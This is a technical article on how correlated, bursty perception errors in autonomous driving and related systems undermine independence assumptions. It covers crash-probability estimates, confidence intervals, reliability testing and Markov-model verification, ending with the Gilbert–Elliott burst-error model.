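Clustering makes a system safer when a single error is enough to cause harm. The controller in the braking example brakes fully after one detection, so a single false detection on an empty road stops the car, and the vehicle behind might hit it. Suppose that false detections occur in 10% of frames, which is far too many for a real car but keeps the numbers comparable. The probability of at least one false detection in eight frames is

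```
independent errors       1 − (1 − p)^k               = 1 − 0.9^8            = 57%
two-state chain          1 − (1 − p) · (1 − r)^(k−1)  = 1 − 0.9 · 0.9778^7   = 23%
```

If the false detections occur mostly in one condition, with the same probabilities as the misses in the glare example, the figure is 17%. Jensen's inequality applies here too, because the probability of no error in *k* frames is the average of (1 − M)^k, which is also convex in *M*. Mixing conditions can therefore only make an error-free run more likely.

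Clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs without changing their average number, which is 0.8 per eight frames in both cases. Among runs with at least one error, the average is 1.4 errors if errors are independent and 3.5 in the chain.

Braking only after two detections in a row reduces false stops, but much less if false detections persist. If errors are independent, the probability that both frames in a given pair contain a false detection is 1%, compared with 10% for one frame. In the chain it is 8%. An analysis that assumes independence would exaggerate both how often the simple controller stops for nothing and how much the second detection helps. Waiting for a second detection also delays braking for real obstacles.

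### Two experiments in closed loop

The formulas cover a car whose only decision is when to start braking. In their 2020 car-following simulations, Piazzoni and colleagues connected a complete driving system, Apollo 3.5, to the LGSVL simulator. They bypassed Apollo's perception and gave the software a list of the true objects, leaving out the vehicle ahead whenever their two-state chain produced a miss. That vehicle drove at an average of 7, 10 or 15 m/s.

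Piazzoni and colleagues varied the long-run probability of detection from 0 to 1 and the average time the chain stayed in a state up to 10 seconds. They ran every experiment at least 30 times. Long gaps mattered more than the detection rate.

The chain formula shows how a detector with a higher miss rate can be safer. At ten frames a second, a detector that misses half of all frames independently has a 0.4% chance of missing eight in a row. A detector that misses only a quarter of frames, but in gaps that last two seconds on average, has a 17% chance. *Perception error modelling for autonomous driving*, a set of slides by Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues on the same experiments, shows two timelines that both have a detection rate of 50% but carry very different risks.

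The simulation separates the effects of miss rate and gap length less cleanly than the formula does. Piazzoni and colleagues plotted safety against the detection rate and the longest gap observed in each run, but a run with a very long gap necessarily has fewer detections. Even so, safety stopped improving once the detection rate reached about 75%, which is hard to explain if the miss rate alone determines the risk.

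In Piazzoni and colleagues' jaywalking scenario, where the tracker failed rather than the detector, frequent errors were more dangerous than rare ones. In the car-following runs, the car coped better with frequent interruptions than with rare ones. They attribute the difference to the obstacle's path. A vehicle ahead is already in the way, so a brief detection is enough to make the car brake. The car treats a pedestrian at the roadside as a danger only if it can predict their movement, which takes several connected detections. If a system needed eight error-free frames for this, it would get them 43% of the time with independent errors at a rate of 10%, and 77% of the time with the chain.

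In *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*, Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023) built a Markov model in which a miss makes further misses likely in the frames that follow. They compared it with an independent-error model in a drone-control simulator, and the Markov model better estimated how well the controller performed.

Samal and colleagues attribute this to bursts of misses, which effectively lower the rate at which the controller receives measurements. In the braking example, with independent misses at 10% and ten frames a second, the average time between the last detection before an interruption and the first one after it is 0.21 seconds. With a persistence of 0.8, it is 0.6 seconds, and a drone can drift a long way off course in that time. Their comparison measures control performance, which averages over good and bad moments. The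 difference between the models should be much larger for rare crashes, because a crash probability multiplies the error over many frames.

### From frame errors to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The template by Salay and colleagues, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), requires developers to choose explicitly between formulas like the ones above. Its top claim is an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors. For each hazardous scenario, the template splits this probability into three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how likely a harmful sequence of errors is in that scenario, and how likely such a sequence is to end in a crash. It then breaks down the second factor by conditions that affect perception, such as rain.

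The linking expression, the formula that converts single-frame error rates into the probability of a harmful sequence, can differ between conditions. Salay and colleagues assume that errors in rain are independent, so the probability of *k* errors in a row is p^k, where p is the single-frame error rate. Errors caused by reflective paint persist across frames, so the probability of the whole sequence can be almost as high as that of a single error. At an error rate of 10%, the probability of eight errors in a row is one in 100 million if the errors are independent, but can be nearly one in ten if they persist.

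Their case study is a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. It uses the lidar detector PointPillars at ten frames a second, followed by a tracker that loses an object after nine consecutive misses. Physical analysis and simulation showed that a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds can be enough to cause a crash, which adds five frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses. The longest approach lasts 55 frames, and Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses among them as a crash, even if they are scattered:

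```
P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) = Σ C(55, l) · p^l · (1 − p)^(55−l)     for l = 14 to 55
```

C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose *l* of the 55 frames. This is the linking expression, and it assumes independent misses.

Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate on daytime images from the public KITTI dataset, recorded in clear summer weather. In ordinary scenes, PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. They raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error, and the formula gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. In crowded scenes, the measured miss rate was lower, at 4.5%, but they had only 67 frames, so the allowance for sampling error raised it to 11%, and the formula gives 2.06 × 10⁻³.

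Weighting the results by how often each kind of scene occurs gives about one harmful sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 m, which makes this at most one crash per 5,000 km. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the estimated rate, mainly because so few were available to test.

All of these figures depend on the independence assumption, and Salay and colleagues write in their conclusion that it fails for unusual cars. If the detector misses such a car once, it will probably miss it every time. Suppose one stopped car in 10,000 is invisible to the detector. These cars alone would contribute as much risk as the whole computed bound, and a test with about 1,500 frames would most likely not include one.

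Counting scattered misses as crashes makes the estimate more cautious, but not by enough to make up for ignoring persistence. If the misses followed a two-state chain with a miss rate of 6.7% and a persistence of 0.8, the probability of 14 consecutive misses somewhere in the 55 frames would be about 3%, nearly 3,000 times the figure for ordinary scenes. The car would crash about every 15 km, so PointPillars' misses are presumably much less persistent than this when a car is directly ahead. However, the miss rate alone cannot rule out that much persistence. Without an assumption about dependence, a miss rate of 6.7% only guarantees that at most 26% of approaches contain 14 or more misses, because the average approach has 3.7 misses and 3.7 / 14 = 0.26.

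*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the same template to the same scenario, but without a linking expression. It counts every miss of the car ahead as a crash, even though a crash still requires 14 misses. With the camera detector YOLOv5 on the driving dataset BDD100K, the miss rate is 23% and the final bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Salay and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the detectors and datasets, but most of it comes from treating one miss, rather than 14, as enough to cause a crash.

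Even this much higher bound isn't strictly a worst case. In the braking example, every crash requires misses in the same eight frames, so the crash probability can't exceed the miss rate. In an approach of 55 frames, 14 misses can fall in several different places, so the probability that they occur somewhere can be up to 55/14, or about four, times the miss rate of a single frame.

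## Estimating error rates from frames that are not independent

The crash probabilities in the previous section assume a known miss rate, but engineers have to estimate it from recorded frames. The dependence between frames that makes eight misses in a row more likely also makes this estimate less precise. A thousand frames from ten drives show ten combinations of street, light and obstacle, each about a hundred times, while a thousand frames from separate drives show a thousand different combinations.

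### What a correlated frame is worth

Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains 100 misses, so the estimated miss rate is 10%. The precision of this estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between misses in consecutive frames. If misses follow a two-state Markov chain in which a miss is followed by another miss with probability 0.8, ρ is (0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.778.

The correlation between frames *k* steps apart is ρ^k, because the first frame's influence shrinks by the same factor at every step. For a long recording of *n* frames, the variance of the estimated miss rate p̂ is therefore

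```
Var(p̂) ≈ p(1 − p)/n · (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …)
       = p(1 − p)/n · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)
```

The factor p(1 − p)/n is the variance for independent frames. Each term 2ρ^k accounts for a frame's correlation with the frames *k* steps before and after it. The powers of ρ add up to ρ / (1 − ρ), which gives the second line. *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* (2015), which applies the same chain to simulated gene networks, contains the full derivation.

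The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give the same variance:

```
n_eff = n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 1,000 · 0.222/1.778 = 125
```

Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, put the effective sample size into standard formulas for binomial confidence intervals. Wilson's formula, one of those they recommend, gives a 95% interval for the miss rate of 8.3% to 12.0% with 1,000 independent frames and 5.9% to 16.5% with 125 effective frames.

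Even the wider interval is somewhat too narrow, because the persistence is also an estimate. The 100 misses form only about 20 bursts, so the data are compatible with a persistence from about 72% to 88%, which corresponds to an effective sample size from 184 down to 71. When Franco and colleagues used a simple estimate of the effective sample size in simulations with clustered data, every type of interval they tested contained the true value less often than it should.

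Some researchers instead count only some of the frames. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, count one frame for every 1 to 10 m driven, a range they chose by judgement. In the braking example, with a persistence of 0.8, eight frames carry as much information as one independent frame. The car covers 2 m between frames, so counting one frame every 16 m would be justified.

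### Variation between drives

The formula above covers bursts that begin and end within a recording. It does not cover conditions that last for a whole drive. One is the glare from the previous section, in which the miss probability *M* is 91% in 10% of drives and 1% in the rest. An estimate from *D* drives of *m* frames each then has the variance

```
Var(p̂) = Var(M)/D + E[M(1 − M)]/(D·m)
```

With ten drives of 100 frames, the first term is 0.00729 and the second is 0.00002. Recording more frames in the same drives reduces only the second term, which is already negligible.

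Survey statisticians express the same result with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Here it is 0.0729 / 0.09 = 0.81. Franco and colleagues use a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, in which the effective sample size is *n* divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) times this correlation, where *m* is the number of frames per drive. For the 1,000 frames, this gives an effective sample size of 12.3. Ten thousand frames from the same ten drives would still give 12.3, while 1,000 frames from 1,000 different drives would give 1,000.

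A drone dataset in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) shows a similar loss. Its 176 sequences are eight renderings each of 22 flight programs. The intraclass correlation is 0.680 for the drone's speed towards or away from the observer, which makes the 176 sequences equivalent to 30.6 independent ones. For the drone's relative acceleration, the correlation is 0.826 and the equivalent number is 26.0.

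There is also a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten drives includes glare. The detector would then miss about ten of the 1,000 frames, and the usual interval would be 0.5% to 1.8%, far below the true rate of 10%. Neither formula would reveal the problem, because the misses would look independent and the drives would look alike. Engineers can avoid this only if they know that glare matters and make sure to record it.

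### Using whole drives as the unit

The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as whether it contained eight misses in a row, and analyse only those. If the runs are independent, the ordinary binomial formulas apply, however strongly the frames within a run depend on one another. In the CARLA braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues, 500 runs produced about 181,000 data points, but the sample size for the crash probability is 500. With 330 crashes, Wilson's interval is 62% to 70%. For conformal bounds on the error over an entire run, the sample size is also the number of runs. The disadvantage is that estimating the probability of rare crashes requires many runs.

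Many quantities, such as a detector's average precision, have no simple variance formula. For these, researchers can use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated data collection by drawing new samples from the existing one. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to the same 6,019 frames from 150 nuScenes scenes that Yatbaz and colleagues used. Each of 2,000 resamples draws 150 scenes with replacement and keeps all the evaluated frames from each scene drawn. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

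Yatbaz and colleagues found at least one miss in 15.25% of those frames. The margin of error would be 0.9 percentage points if the frames were independent, and 5.8 points if all the frames in a scene had the same result. The true margin should lie between these values, and resampling scenes would estimate it.

The same method can compare two conditions. *OccStress* (2025) tests how well networks predict the space around a car when their input is corrupted. Each resample uses the same scenes for the clean and the corrupted data, so differences in difficulty between scenes largely cancel out.

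The choice of resampling unit can change a conclusion. Scenes from one continuous driving log may share a street, a time of day and a camera, so *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) resamples both scenes and whole logs when it compares driving systems before and after extra training. For several of the changes, the interval based on logs includes zero, so the data do not show that the average changed. Resampling larger units can also show how few of them there are. In *Language2Drive* (2026), the intervals for one benchmark are based on 19 original recordings.

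If there is only one long drive, an analyst can use the block bootstrap, which resamples blocks of consecutive frames and so preserves the dependence within each block. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) recommends it for odometry, in which a vehicle estimates its own movement from sensor data. The blocks must be longer than the correlation length, (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ), which is eight frames for the chain above and about 200 when ρ is 0.99.

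In their worked example with that correlation, the average error over 1,000 scans has a margin of 0.83 cm, whereas treating the scans as independent gives 0.06 cm. A recording of 1,000 scans holds only five blocks of 200, too few for a reliable bootstrap. The odometry errors that Rønning and colleagues measured had about the same correlation. They resampled whole tracks for their main results.

### How much test driving a reliability target requires

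Carmakers want to show that safety-relevant perception errors are extremely rare. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates how long a test drive must be to demonstrate a target rate of one error per ten million hours.

They handle dependence on two time scales. For effects that last seconds, such as low sun or a gust of rain, they count runs of errors instead of single frames. If harm requires at least three errors in a row, each such run counts as one event. These events are rare and far apart, so treating them as independent is more reasonable. For weather, they divide the test time according to how common each condition is, which in their example is 65% sun, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow.

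Berk and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which combine the test result with a prior, the probability distribution assigned to the error rate before the test. With a prior that assumes almost nothing, a sensor must run for 19.2 million hours without an error before there is a 95% probability that it meets the target. That is about 2,200 years of continuous driving, with 960,000 of the hours in snow. If the sensor made one error in that time, the test could only support a limit of two errors per ten million hours. Berk and colleagues consider such a test infeasible in most practical cases.

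An error-free test also cannot measure persistence, because that requires at least one miss. Suppose a detector gets 1,000 consecutive frames right. If frames are independent, its miss rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If misses follow a chain with a persistence of 0.8, the limit is 1.5%, and with a persistence of 0.98 it is 12.5%. The recording fits all three cases equally well.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who doubts that tests are independent. Their method finds the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs. In one example, a fleet of autonomous vehicles drives without a fatal accident, and the assessor wants to show that the fatality risk is below one in 100 million per mile, roughly the US average for human drivers. This confidence rises at first but starts to fall after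 enough accident-free miles.

A long accident-free record has two possible explanations. The vehicles may be very safe, or the outcomes may be so strongly correlated that one safe mile guarantees the next, in which case the record contains little more information than its first mile. If a vehicle's risk of a fatal accident is one in ten billion per mile and its miles are independent, it has a 37% chance of driving ten billion miles without one. With perfect correlation, the chance is almost 100% even for a less safe vehicle. Each additional accident-free mile therefore slightly favours the second explanation.

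An accident followed by safe miles rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can therefore eventually approach 100% after some accidents, although the assessor then needs many more miles. Perfect correlation over billions of miles is hardly plausible, and an assessor who could justify an upper limit on persistence would probably avoid the decline in confidence.

### Redundant sensors that fail together

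Errors made at the same moment can also depend on one another. Rønning and colleagues describe an odometry program that treats about 5,700 laser points in one scan as independent measurements. On that assumption, it reports a precision of 0.7 mm, but its actual error is about 6 cm. A calibration or map error shifts all the points together. The program's stated precision would match its errors only if it counted each scan as one or two independent points.

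Cars often carry several sensors for the same task so that one can compensate for another's errors. Berk and colleagues model three identical sensors with majority voting, where the system fails if at least two are wrong at once. Let *p* now be the probability that one sensor is wrong in a given measurement cycle, and ρ the correlation between the errors of two sensors. If both are small,

```
P(at least two of three are wrong) ≈ 3p² + 3pρ
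```

Each sensor in the example makes one error per ten million hours and takes 20 measurements a second, so *p* is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². If the sensors are independent, the system's error rate is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. A correlation of 0.00001 raises it to about 3 × 10⁻¹², roughly seven million times as high. Even at that correlation, the system with voting fails about 33,000 times less often than a single sensor.

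Redundancy can therefore reduce the test effort. If only the complete system has to meet the target of one error per ten million hours, each sensor can have a much higher error rate, and a shorter test can demonstrate that rate. The table gives the error-free driving required for each sensor, with distances calculated at an average of 30 mph. The row for a correlation of 0.1 comes from putting that value into Berk and colleagues' model.

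| Correlation between sensors | Hours | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 | 177,000 |
| 0.1 | about 5 million | about 150 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million | 576 million |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations between neural networks that classify small images. The correlations were 0.71 to 0.74 for pairs of networks trained on the same data. Training on separate data reduced them to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different architecture had little effect. In Berk and colleagues' model, a voting system with an error correlation of 0.6 fails only 10% less often than one sensor.

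These networks were wrong on about 10% to 34% of images, so their correlations may not carry over to the rare errors of a good sensor. The networks also received the same images. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, the correlation fell further, but not enough to achieve the potential reduction in test data. A camera and a radar may fail together less often, because they work on different physical principles.

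A low correlation also has to be demonstrated, which Berk and colleagues expected to require additional testing. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much testing two redundant networks would need if the system fails only when both are wrong. To gain most of the benefit of independence, the correlation must be no larger than the error probability allowed for each network, which is the square root of the failure probability allowed for the system. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is this small takes about as many labelled frames as testing the complete system directly, or 1.5 trillion by their most favourable estimate.

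## When a Markov model built from per-state error rates is unsound

A real controller steers, brakes and releases the brake many times, and each perception error changes the state in which the next one occurs, so the probability of a crash has no simple formula like the one for eight misses in a row. Engineers put the measured error rates into a Markov model of the whole loop and run a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely the model is to reach an unsafe state. The analysis is sound if the true probability of a crash never exceeds the computed bound. An analysis that uses a model built from per-state error rates can be unsound even when every rate is correct.

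### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

To build the model, an engineer divides the possible states into bins, runs labelled images through the network, and counts how often each output occurs in each bin. These frequencies become the model's transition probabilities. The controller and the physics are known, so the model checker can compute where each output would take the vehicle and add up the probabilities of all paths that end in an unsafe state.

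*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to design controllers for mobile robots and for cars that monitor their driver's attention. A year later, Păsăreanu and colleagues applied it to TaxiNet, the network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's position into five strips 3.2 m wide, and its heading into left, straight and right. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35° away from it.

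The published tables are small enough to follow one failure by hand. An aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet reports that it points left with probability 30.4%, and the controller then usually turns right. Including some rarer combinations of errors, the probability of a right turn is 26.6%. After the turn, the aircraft is one strip to the right and points right. If TaxiNet again reports "left" (10.7%) and places the aircraft on the centre line (33.9%), the controller turns right again and the heading passes 35°. Including rarer combinations, the probability of this second turn is 3.7%, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 1%. The model checker PRISM adds up all such sequences over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

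The figure of 10.7% is an average over all test images in which the aircraft points right. In this sequence, however, the aircraft points right because TaxiNet has just falsely reported "left". Suppose worn markings caused the false report and make the same report 80% likely in the next image. The probability of the sequence is then about 7%, although the confusion matrix may be the same.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume images are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't change over time, and describe the result as an average-case analysis. They add that the system steers only from one waypoint to the next, so a short run is enough. A short run limits how many errors can accumulate, but in this model two errors are enough to cause a failure.

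### Intervals instead of single numbers

To allow for the limited data in each bin, Cleaveland and colleagues give the model checker a Clopper–Pearson interval. If the data points are independent, a 95% interval contains the true probability at least 95% of the time. For 100 misses in 1,000 frames, this interval is 8.2% to 12.0%. To be 95% confident that all the intervals in a model contain their true probabilities, they divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the bins.

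These intervals cover only the average detection probability in a bin, which may be higher at the near edge than at the far edge. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate this variation by fitting a smooth curve of detection probability against distance. They then widen the interval at both ends by the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin:

```
[ lower limit − δ,  upper limit + δ ]
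```

The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a Markov model in which transition probabilities are known only to lie in given intervals and some choices are left open, such as where in a bin the car is. The model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of safety over all permitted values and choices. By the accompanying theorem, the true probability of safety lies between these bounds with the chosen confidence. The proof requires δ to be at least as large as the real variation within each bin.

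For the braking study in CARLA, Cleaveland and colleagues collected data for YOLO11 in 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 m from a parked car. They also ran 500 braking tests at 20 m/s, of which 330 ended in a crash, so the true probability of safety was between 30% and 38% with 95% confidence. The full method's range contained this interval for every bin width they tried. Without widening by δ, the method worked only for small bins. The range from a baseline that used the measured frequencies directly never contained the true value.

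Ordinary sampling error explains little of the baseline's failure. Each 5 m bin holds about 4,300 of the 181,000 data points, so if the points were independent, the frequencies would typically be wrong by less than one percentage point. Variation within bins, the different speeds of the two sets of runs, and dependence between frames are all possible causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

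The 4,300 data points in a bin also come from only 500 runs, each contributing eight or nine consecutive frames. With 42 bins and a detection probability of 50%, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends about 2.5 percentage points to each side. If all the frames from a run gave the same result, the interval would need to extend about 7.

The full method's success in CARLA is evidence that it can cope with a trained detector. But a system that crashes in two out of three simulations is an easy case, because its crashes don't depend on long, improbable sequences of missed detections. The other case study could not test the independence assumption, because its artificial detector draws each frame's result independently.

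### Checking the model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues build an IMDP in a similar way, then test whether it still describes the system in a new environment. They record runs there, count the estimates in each bin, and use the counts to calculate a posterior distribution over the bin's error probabilities. Their confidence that the model is valid in that bin is the share of the posterior that lies inside the model's intervals. They summarise the bins by their median confidence.

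One test used a simulated agent that had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. In four datasets from the original environment, the median confidence was between 65% and 78%, and the agent always succeeded. In ten environments where Peper and colleagues had added a bias of at least 2.45 units to the estimates, the confidence was zero and the success rate ranged from 2.5% to 51%. They left out smaller biases because they could not conclusively label those environments as inside or outside the model.

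The check detects changes in how often each error occurs but ignores their order. Suppose misses occur at a rate of 10% in both environments, but are independent in the original and come in long bursts in the new one. The counts would be about the same, though with larger random fluctuations in the new environment, and the model would probably pass. The median also allows almost half of the bins to be invalid, possibly including those closest to an obstacle. Peper and colleagues offer the minimum over all bins as a more cautious alternative, but the minimum is low whenever a few bins have little data.

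### Where the proofs assume fresh errors

Each of these methods relies on the independence assumption at an identifiable point. Calinescu and colleagues start with a model of perfect perception and multiply each observation step by a misclassification probability. Leaving aside their run-time checks, the new transition probability is

```
P(new true class | old state) · p(reported class | new true class)
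```

The second factor depends only on the new true class. A wrong report one step earlier therefore has no effect on it.

In the equations of Cleaveland and colleagues, the image depends on the car's state x(t) and a noise term v(t), but they don't specify whether the noise at one time is related to the noise at the next. The proof of the theorem, however, assigns the detector a fixed probability P_x of reporting the obstacle when the car is in state x. This is correct if the noise is drawn independently in each frame. If v(t) includes glare that lasts for seconds, the probability also depends on earlier results, and the proof does not apply.

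Peper and colleagues can treat the true state and the estimate together as the state of a Markov chain because the environment takes a new value at every step. If fog lasted for several steps, the pair would not form a Markov chain, because earlier errors would reveal something about the fog. Their model stores the current estimate, so it could make the next error depend on the current error. But the algorithm that calculates the intervals groups the data by true state alone, so it doesn't use the estimate this way.

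The theorems are correct for the systems they describe. The difficulty arises when an engineer applies them to a detector whose errors persist.

### What an interval has to contain

An IMDP may seem to allow for persistent misses. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) makes the common assumption that a different probability from the interval can apply each time the system returns to the same state and takes the same action. The miss probability can therefore change from frame to frame in any pattern, including one that depends on earlier misses.

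This freedom is enough to cover correlated errors under one condition. For every possible history of states and outputs, the probability of a miss given that history must lie in the interval:

```
l ≤ P(miss at t | all states and outputs so far) ≤ u
```

If the condition holds, one of the patterns the model checker considers reproduces the true probabilities exactly, so the highest crash probability over all patterns is at least the true one. In the braking example, the probability of eight misses in a row is the product of eight conditional probabilities, each at most u, so it is at most u⁸.

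A confidence interval computed from per-frame counts estimates the miss rate in a bin, which is the average of the miss probabilities conditional on each history that leads to that bin. The interval can contain this average without containing the individual probabilities.

In the two-state chain with a miss rate of 10% and a persistence of 80%, the conditional miss probability is 2.2% after a hit and 80% after a miss. Both lie outside the interval from 8.2% to 12.0%. The model checker would report a crash probability of at most 0.12⁸, or about one in 23 million, but the true probability is one in 48.

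More data of the same kind makes the result worse. With 100,000 independent frames, the interval would narrow to 9.8–10.2%, and the computed upper limit would fall to about one in 85 million. The interval would estimate the miss rate very precisely but would still be far from 80%.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two ways to read such intervals. The true error probabilities can be fixed but unknown for the whole run, or they can vary within the intervals at each step. They study shields, which are programs that block a controller's unsafe actions, and choose the second reading because it is more cautious. Neither reading helps with the glare detector. Its miss probability may well be constant within each approach, but an interval around 10% excludes the 91% that applies in glare.

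### Adding the last output to the state

One repair is to sort the frames by distance and by whether the previous frame was a hit or a miss. The model then has one interval for the miss rate after a hit and another for the rate after a miss. This removes the problem completely for the two-state chain, because outputs before the previous frame add no further information.

The drawback is that each interval is based on less data. In 1,000 frames with 100 misses, only about 100 frames follow a miss. If 80 of these are also misses, the 95% interval for the persistence is 71% to 87%. With the same data at every distance, the upper limit on the crash probability is 0.12 × 0.873⁷, or 4.6%. This is about twice the true value of 2.1%, but it is a valid upper limit as long as all the intervals contain the true values.

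If a hidden condition causes the misses, storing one previous output may not be enough. For the glare detector, a model that stores only the last output gives a crash probability of 2.7% instead of the true 4.7%, because a second miss raises the miss probability further, from 83% to 91%. Storing two outputs brings the estimate to within a hundredth of the true value. Two outputs are enough here because the two conditions are very different, so two misses are almost proof of glare. If the conditions differed less, the model would need to store more outputs, and each additional output doubles the number of bins.

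Correcting the model by adding the detector's previous output takes more data when the detector has more than two possible outputs. TaxiNet's position and heading classes form 15 combinations, so a joint confusion matrix has 225 entries. Adding the previous output would raise this to 3,375 entries, with an average of about three of the 11,108 test images for each.

The frames also have to come from continuous recordings. Peper and colleagues placed their simulated agent in each of 576 bins and collected 200 estimates in each. Estimates collected this way don't come from successive frames of a run, so they cannot show how one error affects the next.

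If an engineer already suspects a particular condition, a separate model for each condition needs less data. Watson, Alur and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If bright and dark runs are equally common and the light stays the same throughout each run, a pooled model gives a 2.1% chance of three wrong headings in a row, and separate models give 4.9%.

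Watson and colleagues can also bound the probability of failure when the order of the conditions is unknown. Their method relies on an expert to name the conditions and supply images for each, and it still treats errors within a condition as independent.

### Widening the intervals

An engineer can also leave the state unchanged and widen each interval to cover every history. For the two-state chain, the interval becomes 2.2% to 80%. The model remains small, but its result becomes very cautious. The upper limit on the crash probability is 0.8⁸, or 17%, because the model checker can apply the 80% even to the first frame. For the glare detector, the interval from 1% to 91% gives an upper limit of 47%, which amounts to assuming glare in every approach.

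Both limits are higher than 10%, the limit that holds without any assumption about dependence. The widened IMDP therefore gives a weaker bound than using no model in this example. But the 10% limit applies only if every crash includes a miss in one particular frame. A controller that brakes and releases several times may have no such frame, in which case the widened IMDP may still be useful.

Per-frame counts also don't show how wide the interval has to be. To set the width, the engineer needs either recorded sequences or a defensible judgement about the worst condition. If recorded sequences are available, adding the last output to the model is usually better than using an interval. In the extreme case, the interval model records only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. Scarbro and Mangal compared their method with a shield of this kind and found that the shield can be too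 cautious to use.

The intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues are sometimes wide enough to cover correlated errors, but only by accident. For their artificial detector, the average miss probability in a bin from 30 to 40 m is about 50%, and widening by δ gives an interval of 25% to 75%, even before sampling error is added. This interval would cover a real detector that missed 70% of frames after a miss. With a bin from 32.5 to 37.5 m, the interval is only 38% to 62%, which would not cover the same detector.

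### When the assumption is good enough

Fine bins and a fast-changing scene can make the independence assumption adequate. If misses cluster only because distance changes slowly, narrow distance bins remove the clustering. If misses also depend on the background, they are still close to independent when the vehicle sees a new stretch of road in every frame. Fine bins also make the model more precise. When Peper and colleagues halved their bin width from 1.0 to 0.5, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 3.6% to 99.98%.

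The amount of correlation that is tolerable depends on how many errors it takes to cause harm. For a miss rate of 10%, the table shows the probability of a run of misses in a two-state chain divided by its probability when misses are independent.

| Correlation between consecutive frames | Persistence | Two misses in a row | Eight misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
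| 0.05 | 14.5% | 1.5 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 1.9 | 89 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 2.8 | 1,350 |

Assuming that errors are independent is tolerable at correlations many engineers would consider small if a failure takes two misses, but if it takes eight, a correlation of 0.1 makes the result wrong by a factor of 89. Braking for a stationary obstacle is an unfavourable case for this assumption because the same obstacle, with the same colour and shape, stays in view however quickly the background changes.

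Engineers with continuous recordings can check, for each bin, whether the miss rates after a hit and after a miss both lie inside the model's interval. An interval with an upper limit of 12% around a miss rate of 10% allows a correlation of about 0.02 between consecutive frames. Because a hidden condition may become apparent only after several misses, they should repeat the comparison for frames that follow two or three misses in a row, as far as the data allow.

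## Error models with a hidden condition

Storing past outputs accounts for glare only indirectly, since they matter only as evidence about the light. An engineer can instead add a variable for the lighting condition itself, even if nobody recorded it, and infer how it behaves from the pattern of hits and misses.

### The two-state error model

The standard model of this kind comes from telecommunications. E. N. Gilbert introduced it in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* (1960) because radio static and switching transients produce errors in groups, which independent trials don't reproduce. In Gilbert's version, errors occur only when the channel is in a bad state. E. O. Elliott later allowed errors in the good state too, in what engineers now call the Gilbert–Elliott model.

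Applied to a detector, it has four parameters:

```
α   = P(bad in the next frame | good now)       m_G = P(miss | good)
β   = P(good in the next frame | bad now)       m_B = P(miss | bad)
```

Once the state is known, misses are independent. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld, in *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*, and the online tutorial LNTwww's *Burst Error Channels* derive its main properties, which in this notation are

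```
share of time in the bad state     w = α / (α + β)
miss rate                          p = (1 − w) · m_G + w · m_B
average stay in the bad state      1 / β frames
autocorrelation after k frames     (m_B − p)(p − m_G) / (p(1 − p)) · (1 − α − β)^k
```

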